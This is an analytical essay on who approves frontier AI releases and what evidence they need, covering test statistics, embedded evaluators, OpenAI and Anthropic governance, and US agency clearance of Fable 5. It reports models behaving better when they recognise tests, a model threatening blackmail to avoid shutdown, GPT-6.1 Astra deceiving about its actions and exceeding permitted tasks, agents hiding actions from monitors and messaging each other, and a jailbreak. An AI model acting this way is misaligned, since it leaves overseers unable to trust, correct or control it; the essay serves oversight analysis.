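Suppose a developer reports that its model ran 100 tests without a dangerous failure. If the model fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This equals 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.03 and is lower when *p* is higher, so the tests rule out a failure rate above about 3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The rate could still be just below 3 per cent, which would mean almost 30,000 failures in a million uses.

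For larger numbers of runs, the limit is close to three divided by the number of runs.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 100 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If each run takes ten minutes and the testers can do 50 at once, they need 100 hours, or just over four days. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs. An approver with less than a week can establish a low failure rate for short tasks, but probably not for tasks that take the model a whole day.

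An outside approver needs to see the failed tests too, because a developer that submitted only its best batch of test runs could make a model look much safer than it is without falsifying any results. A model with a true failure rate of 3 per cent has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 100 runs without a failure. If the developer runs ten separate batches of 100, the chance that at least one batch has no failures rises to about 39 per cent.

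The runs must also resemble real use. A hundred runs of the same ten requests mainly provide information about those ten requests. The calculation doesn't work for skilled attackers, because they choose their requests, learn from each refusal and share what works. So the approver also needs people who try hard to defeat the safeguards, and she should ask how long they tried.

### When the model recognises the test

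A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of the test runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. If all 30,000 runs are clean, only the 3,000 it did not recognise are evidence about its behaviour in real use. The approver can then rule out only failure rates above 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit she thought she had established. If the model recognises every test, she learns nothing from the clean record about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

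OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to take "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for the o3 model, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for a smaller one. But OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might have affected the results. Some of the improvement may therefore occur only in tests.

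Careless test design can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 AISI report that criticised such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. In a well-known Anthropic experiment, a model threatened to reveal a man's affair to stop him from shutting it down, but the researchers had deliberately closed off its other options. An approver should ask how the model behaves in a similar situation where it has nothing to gain from misbehaving.

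Records of how a model behaves when staff use it for ordinary work can supplement staged tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. An approver can ask for similar records, but by the time they exist, the model has already had a chance to do harm inside the company.

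### What outside testers have been given and found

Better access can help outside reviewers find flaws, as a pilot review at OpenAI showed in 2026. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. From 21 July to 11 August, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They used company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

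The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. They would have been very unlikely to find this one by sending questions to a model from outside. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting the safeguards it had in use, but they had not verified the fixes. An approver who relied on the review would have good evidence that the flaws had existed, but would have to trust OpenAI's statement that it had fixed them.

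OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. The evaluators expected future reviews to be more transparent.

A small team can be given more evidence than it has time to review. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack first had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An approver in that position needs more people or more time, and should describe what it did not read.

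### The promise to embed outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could follow a model through training and question the people who made it.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs permission to publish.

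OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four evaluators. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of two of them.

| Arrangement | Agreed work | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with near-employee access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
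| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert controls | OpenAI can request redactions; statements by staff need its formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR will also study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

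OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

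Employees may also be reluctant to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account and said the dismissals were for breaches of its rules on sensitive information. In either case, a lack of complaints in interviews is not strong evidence that employees have none.

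The four projects are also narrow in scope for someone who has to approve a release. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce is not due to learn how test results affect release decisions until a second assessment in early 2027. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter.

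Under its terms, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and can raise concerns with the committee directly. This could strengthen the committee as an approver, because it can halt a release but otherwise relies on OpenAI for information. Transluce itself cannot stop a release.

### Who pays and appoints the evaluators

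The developers choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use them to exclude a difficult critic. Large banks, by contrast, cannot choose the examiners whom regulators place inside them. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to these examiners but admits that the parallel is imperfect.

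Evaluators differ in whether they take money from the developers they assess. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides workspace. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations but does accept access and free use of the models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

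A nonprofit that refuses payment still has a conflict of interest if its reputation depends on access to frontier models, because it may hesitate to publish a finding that could stop a developer from inviting it back. Developers could reduce that pressure by granting access for fixed terms of several years and agreeing not to end it early over an unfavourable report. The auditors in September's White House accord face the same problem, since that accord is also voluntary.

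### Why developers limit access

Developers reasonably worry that an evaluator could misuse an unfiltered model, and that leaked notes on getting past its safeguards would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks with background checks, temporary accounts, logs of every file opened and supervised reading rooms. The METR and Redwood review used some of these methods and still found serious flaws.

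Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator may soon work for a rival and will still know what she learned. Even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal something about its size and design. Anthropic therefore withholds its models' architecture by default and keeps METR's embedded team separate from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. If a design secret is also evidence about risk, the developer could show it to one evaluator under strict conditions. If the developer refuses, the evaluator should be free to publish which question she could not answer.

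Longer reviews take up employees' time and can delay a launch. Developers can save some of that time by appointing one person to handle evaluators' requests and agreeing on standard terms before a model is ready. They can also let evaluators start earlier, as Anthropic has done by letting CAISI and AISI test its systems at various stages of development. Evaluators can then use the last week before launch to check the final version for changes made after the main tests, such as a weakened filter.

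## Getting approval from a board, a trust or a partner company

Outside evaluators can report a weakened filter in the last week before launch, but someone else has to decide whether to launch. That decision may belong to a committee of directors, a trust that elects directors, or a partner company with a contract. A release team that needs consent from one of these bodies should know who appoints it, what it can stop, what the company must tell it, and whether it has ever refused.

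### OpenAI's route from staff to directors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the early steps. Staff test a model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research, then write up what the model can do and which safeguards will contain it. The company's leadership appoints a panel of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, to review these reports and recommend whether to go ahead. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. He can also decide without the group, so its members can't hold up a release by failing to meet.

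OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can overrule Sam Altman, the chief executive. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the committee from among its own directors. Altman was a member when OpenAI created the committee in May 2024. He left that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, became chair. OpenAI also reported that month that the committee had reviewed the safety tests for its o1 model.

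Kolter testified in May 2026 that nobody had resisted the committee's two formal requests for delay. Not For Private Gain points out that the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why. Kolter also mentioned asking for more data "prior to final review", which suggests that the committee routinely looks at major models. A release team should schedule time for the committee's review even if the rules don't require a vote on every model.

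The committee has had to judge at least one model without a complete written standard. The *Preparedness Framework* left the safeguards for models at its highest risk level, "critical", to a later version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, placed GPT-6 Astra at that level for hacking. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI hadn't yet updated the framework. The committee could still have stopped Astra, because it can halt even a model that passes every threshold. But a director who wants to refuse approval will find it harder to persuade colleagues if there is no written requirement that the model has failed to meet.

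### What the attorneys general can see

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a role because OpenAI's parent is a charity. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice described as "all of humanity" for OpenAI. In October 2025, both offices agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, although the group still thought the restructuring went against the charity's mission.

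The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General requires the nonprofit and the company to sign an agreement that gives the committee its approval right over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with earlier practice. OpenAI has to send the agreement to the attorney general but doesn't have to publish it, and it hasn't publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security". A model that flatters users into bad medical decisions might count as a safety problem or merely as a poor product, and whether the committee's contractual right applies may depend on which view the company takes.

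The attorney general learns more about changes to this structure than about individual models.

| What OpenAI or its nonprofit does | What the memorandum requires it to tell California |
|---|---|
| Agrees to a change of control, a new company mission, weaker nonprofit rights over directors, or moving a headquarters out of California | Written notice at least 21 days before the nonprofit consents |
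| Materially changes the committee's authority | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
| Signs or materially amends the agreement on the committee's approval right | A copy, promptly |
| Releases a model | No specific notice |
| Delays a model at the committee's request | No specific notice |

In effect, the attorneys general approved the nonprofit's strategy committee and its powers, and left decisions about individual models to the committee. California's officials can still ask about a particular model. Senior company staff must be available to meet them every quarter, and committee members twice a year. But if OpenAI launches a model just after a quarterly meeting, the officials might not discuss it with the company until almost three months after its release.

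Under the memorandum, if the nonprofit and the company can't agree on the staff, technology or other support that the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit board's view prevails. The board could therefore insist on full-time safety staff for the committee, but most of the nonprofit's directors are also directors of the company.

The attorneys general tried to reduce this overlap by giving OpenAI a year after the restructuring to have at least one director besides Kolter who serves only on the nonprofit's board. About a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI hadn't named one. OpenAI had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but each joined both boards and runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI.

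Both attorneys general can go to court. Kathy Jennings of Delaware told Delaware Public Media (2025), "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued first, on 16 November 2026, over the attack on Hugging Face. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from what he considers risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports.

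Bonta was able to sue a year after agreeing not to oppose the restructuring because the memorandum had expressly reserved his rights. A developer that obtains a statement of no objection should check what the statement leaves the approver free to do later. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also names the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to oversee the company, as a defendant alongside it.

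### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had shown more deception than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. This was a serious fault because OpenAI had designed the model to work with less human help.

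OpenAI has not said publicly who decided to shelve the model. Jain explained the reasons but didn't attribute the decision to the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group or the directors' committee. When OpenAI wrote in November about how it manages risk, it referred only to what "we" had done. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that the company appeared to have made it without any outside authority.

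Management may have withdrawn the model before the committee reviewed it. The committee may have asked questions that management couldn't answer, or it may have ordered the halt. If management acted alone, the case is evidence that OpenAI's executives were cautious that month, but it doesn't show whether the committee could stop a launch they wanted. Not For Private Gain had already asked OpenAI to use the annual report required by the restructuring terms to disclose when and how the committee has delayed or halted models. With that disclosure, outsiders could tell which of these happened.

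### Microsoft and the joint Deployment Safety Board

A partner company can also have a right to review a release. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine powerful models before either company deployed them. They have published little about its voting rule or what each company had to disclose to it. Most of what is known about its use comes from disputes over GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023.

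In June 2024 Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without the joint board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that some had used an early version that the joint board hadn't reviewed.

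In a fuller account in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025, Keach Hagey reported that OpenAI's independent directors learned about the India tests only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the tests during the meeting. Hagey also reported that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. When Helen Toner asked for proof, she found that it had approved only one.

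A later dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had said the model didn't need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who didn't know where Altman had got that impression. When Toner publicly criticised Altman's candour in 2024, Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, replied that WilmerHale's review had found no link between the firing and product safety. He didn't address whether the company had skipped a safety review.

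The joint board couldn't object to a model that nobody had submitted to it. If an executive who wants to launch can also decide that a change is too small to need review, they can bypass the approver without overruling it. The developer and its partner should therefore give that decision to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date, and send the approver a list of the changes that person has exempted.

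It isn't clear whether the Deployment Safety Board still reviews models, because the two companies' public summary of their October 2025 agreement doesn't mention it. Each time a developer in a similar partnership renegotiates its contract, it should check whether any old safety arrangement still applies.

That 2025 agreement did create another outside check. If OpenAI declared that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most valuable work, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. In April 2026 the companies agreed that the payments would run until 2030, subject to a cap, however far OpenAI's technology had advanced. The software developer Simon Willison, who traced the history of the AGI clause, treated it as no longer in effect. The panel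 therefore seems to have lost its purpose. Even under the 2025 terms, it would have judged whether a model was AGI, not whether it was safe to release.

### Anthropic's trust, board and outside reviewers

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't stop a release directly. The company chose the first trustees in 2023, and the trustees now elect their own successors. Their main power is to elect and remove some of the company's directors, under a plan that would let them choose a majority within four years. They elected Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. They made two more appointments in early 2026. The second, the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan in April, gave the trust's appointees a majority on the board.

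These appointments are the only publicly known uses of the trust's power. There is no publicly known case of the trust removing a director, or of the directors it elected blocking a model. Anthropic says it must notify the trust before certain actions that could significantly alter the business, though a model release is not obviously one of them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which covers catastrophic risks, leaves release decisions largely to management. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the safeguards were good enough and shared their decision with the board and the trust. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The trustees can therefore object, but can't use a veto, when the board relaxes a rule, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped the company's pledge to pause.

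The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave outsiders a larger role in checking the company's reasoning. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, and in some circumstances it must give outside reviewers a complete or nearly complete copy to assess publicly. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but has committed to choosing people without major conflicts of interest. The reviewers can't block a release, though their assessments can embarrass the company.

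If the trustees learned on Monday that Anthropic would release a model on Friday, and they thought the safeguards were too weak, they could ask the directors they elected to intervene. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace them, but they would have to find suitable people, and the new directors would have to meet and vote before Friday. The trust is better suited to choosing cautious directors over several years than to stopping one model in a week. A release team should therefore focus on the board, while checking that the trustees have received the same documents.

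According to Anthropic's published description of the trust, a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the company's stock-market filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the trust, which is consistent with that provision. The trustees have to consider this possibility before they confront management over a popular product.

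### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a formal internal approval step and gives no outside trust or partner a vote. When a model reaches one of the framework's dangerous capability levels, staff write a safety case, and a corporate governance body must judge the case adequate before general release. The 2025 framework's examples of such bodies include Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council.

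Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from 2025, gives the decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more tests, demand stronger safeguards or approve the release. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. An outside body negotiating with Meta would probably find fewer parties with a declared right to approve an agreement than at OpenAI, but it would have more reason to find out what Zuckerberg thinks.

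### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The Cato Institute describes a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", released by the White House and leading AI companies, that has the same four parts as the accord. This is very probably the accord's text, although Cato doesn't call it the accord.

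Under the Joint Commitment, each company must set up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and give an internal team the authority to implement them. An external auditor then evaluates whether the company has done both. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal team and examines the auditor's reports.

A company could do all of this and still release a dangerous model, because Cato's summary mentions no power for the auditor or the committee to stop a launch. The auditor checks the company's process, so if the company's rules allow it to release a model that can break into hospital networks, and its staff follow those rules, the company could still pass the audit.

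Cato notes that the document doesn't name an agency to decide whether controls are "robust", or specify whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. The companies choose their own auditors, who need no government licence. The Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking a public promise, which would give the accord some legal force, but nobody has tested this. It couldn't punish a new developer on those grounds if the developer had never signed.

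When OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators in November, it wrote that they "support our commitments" under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme satisfies the accord, although it falls short of what Altman had promised in September. But Cato describes an auditor who checks whether a company has adopted its controls and empowered its internal team. Mowshowitz acknowledges that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so the programme may be a useful step towards an audit but hardly counts as one.

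Anthropic's arrangement with METR also helps with outside assessment. Less is publicly known about the board committees. OpenAI could argue that the Safety and Security Committee already meets the requirement, but that depends on what the accord means by "independent", because most of the committee's members also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

### When a board's approval is worth having

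Directors have advantages over a government reviewer. They can see trade secrets without weeks of negotiation over access, they know the company's history with earlier models, and a small committee can meet by phone the same evening. OpenAI's committee oversees model development as well as deployment, so it can ask about experiments that no outside agency knows exist.

The events before the attack on Hugging Face show that this authority achieves little without information. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since 12 May, according to Not For Private Gain. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. The attack followed within a week. The committee could have ordered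 a stop if it had heard about any of these events, but it isn't public whether anyone told it.

Directors who do get the information may still worry about losing their seats. The California memorandum names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but sets no fixed term. It requires notice of changes to the committee's authority and doesn't mention changes to its membership. The nonprofit's board, which includes Altman, could replace the chair, and it isn't clear that it would have to warn California. Delaware may be better protected, because OpenAI promised the state's attorney general advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". Committee members will also remember that most of the directors who fired Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days.

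Jackson objects to leaving the decision with the company at all. A developer gains from having the best model on the market, and after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He argues that even if OpenAI behaves well, competitors may use the delay to overtake it. One reader replied that only the company that created a model can decide not to release it. This is true of a decision to hold back, since no government can make a cautious company launch, but it doesn't address Jackson's concern about companies that want to launch when they shouldn't.

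A board committee is most useful when management is undecided, or when the danger is inside the company and an outsider would learn of it too late. It protects much less against a launch that the chief executive badly wants. An agency that relies on a committee's approval should ask for the written decision and the reasons for it, and ask whether members spoke to any evaluator without management present. The attorneys general could also ask OpenAI for 21 days' notice before it replaces the committee's chair, the same notice it must already give before moving its headquarters out of California.

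## Getting clearance from a government with several agencies

Putnam argued that writers who use "the state" to mean a country's central decision-makers should treat it as a plural noun, because those people often disagree about what the national interest requires. A developer that wants the US government's consent to a release has to deal with this disagreement. Its model may go to testers at the Commerce Department, hacking specialists at the NSA and officials at the Treasury, and one office may be satisfied while another prepares to object.

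An agency's approval normally binds only that agency, and only on matters the law assigns to it. If the NSA finds that a model falls below its threshold, the Commerce Department can still restrict the model's export under a different law. The president can usually settle a dispute between agencies that answer to him, but he can also change his mind, as he did when he called off the signing in May. His agreement doesn't bind the states either. California sued OpenAI less than two months after the company signed its accord with the White House.

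### The order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 divides responsibility for frontier models among several agencies. According to the Federal Register text, three cabinet members are jointly responsible for setting up the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework: the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They must consult the White House chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; the president's science and technology assistant; and the Secretary of Commerce, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of CAISI. Other agencies can join in "as appropriate".

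BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists the addition of Commerce to this chain as one of two notable differences from the draft that Trump refused to sign in May. The other is the shorter period of government access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14 days.

The NSA's director has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others before deciding whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The benchmark for that decision measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

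If a developer planned to give a covered model to 40 partners on 1 March 2027 and offered the government the full 30 days of access, it would hand the model over by 30 January. The government does not have to give an answer when the 30 days end. The developer can go ahead on day 31, but without any approval. The government's silence has no legal effect, unlike silence under a non-objection rule.

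Section 3(c), the clause on licensing, only prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence. They keep their powers under other laws, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer could therefore follow the voluntary process exactly, receive an export ban the next day and have no claim under the order.

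### CAISI's agreements

Developers were sharing models with the government before the order. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute could test the models and suggest safety improvements, but the companies did not have to adopt them.

Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the order divided testing among several national security organisations instead of making CAISI the main tester, reportedly because some officials wanted security matters to stay with the traditional agencies. A developer that had spent two years building a relationship with CAISI now also had to persuade people at the NSA and CISA, and CAISI could not speak for them.

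### The framework that the White House kept private

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The White House said it had met the 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small company planning to publish a model's weights, for example, would not know whether officials expect 30 days with the model first or which office to call, while a large rival would. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has called for the framework to be published.

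The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on known questions, and foreign intelligence services could learn what American agencies worry about. Officials could still publish which office receives a model and how many days the office has, because publishing those rules creates neither risk.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5, day by day

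Anthropic released two new versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking requests. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models,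 so it stood to lose money if Fable became unavailable. Amazon would not discuss the calls, and told Axios only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, and failed, one of them told Axios. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing an unexplained "national security threat". The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

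Axios reported that the White House sent the letter, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. Export rules can apply to people inside the United States because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country.

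Anthropic complied but objected publicly the same evening. It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would more or less stop new frontier releases. In later tests, it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

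Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, but an outside expert's account agrees with the results. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen expert.

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of American organisations that officials had approved. On 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable, the public version, and the public regained access the next day, after 19 days without it. Anthropic was still working with officials on wider access to Mythos 5.

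Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks with Anthropic making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, especially on access by foreign nationals.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company promises to give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and to assign its own engineers to help test them. It also promises to tell officials quickly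 about serious jailbreaks and to supply computing power for government tests. Anthropic presents all this as its own commitment. The government may have required some of it before lifting the controls, but no published list of conditions confirms that.

### Whether any agency had cleared the models

Some part of the US government had very probably tested Fable's safeguards before the launch, but there is no good evidence that any agency had cleared the release.

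The evidence of testing comes from Anthropic. On 12 June it wrote that the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and its own teams had worked with it to attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch. It didn't name the US agency or give the US government's share of those hours. On 30 June Anthropic added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It didn't say when CAISI tested the old ones, so that test could have taken place after the suspension.

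A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times that it planned to release Fable on 9 June, and that the government did not object. Anthropic may have taken this as consent, but officials apparently did not. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, several sources say the government had made it clear that this release would be the first test of the new order. But the framework meant to explain how such a test would work was not due until 53 days after the launch.

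One office's testing and the silence of several others did not bind the officials who could impose export controls. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if it did test the old safeguards before 9 June, one branch of the department would have examined them a few days or weeks before another helped take the model off the market.

Over ten weeks, Anthropic had dealt with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies, which covers most of the offices in section 3 of the order. None of them had given it a decision.

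### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request because of cybersecurity risks. Hours later, Anthropic announced its partial permission for Mythos 5. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available in July.

A company can in principle refuse a request, but OpenAI received this one while its main competitor's best models were offline by government order. One person told Axios that the ultimate effect of the Fable order would be that companies "will not screw with the White House". On 13 June Axios quoted an official who did not regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed the standard Mythos had set. Yet two weeks later the administration wanted limits on GPT-5.6, so officials either thought it had reached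 that standard or had changed the standard.

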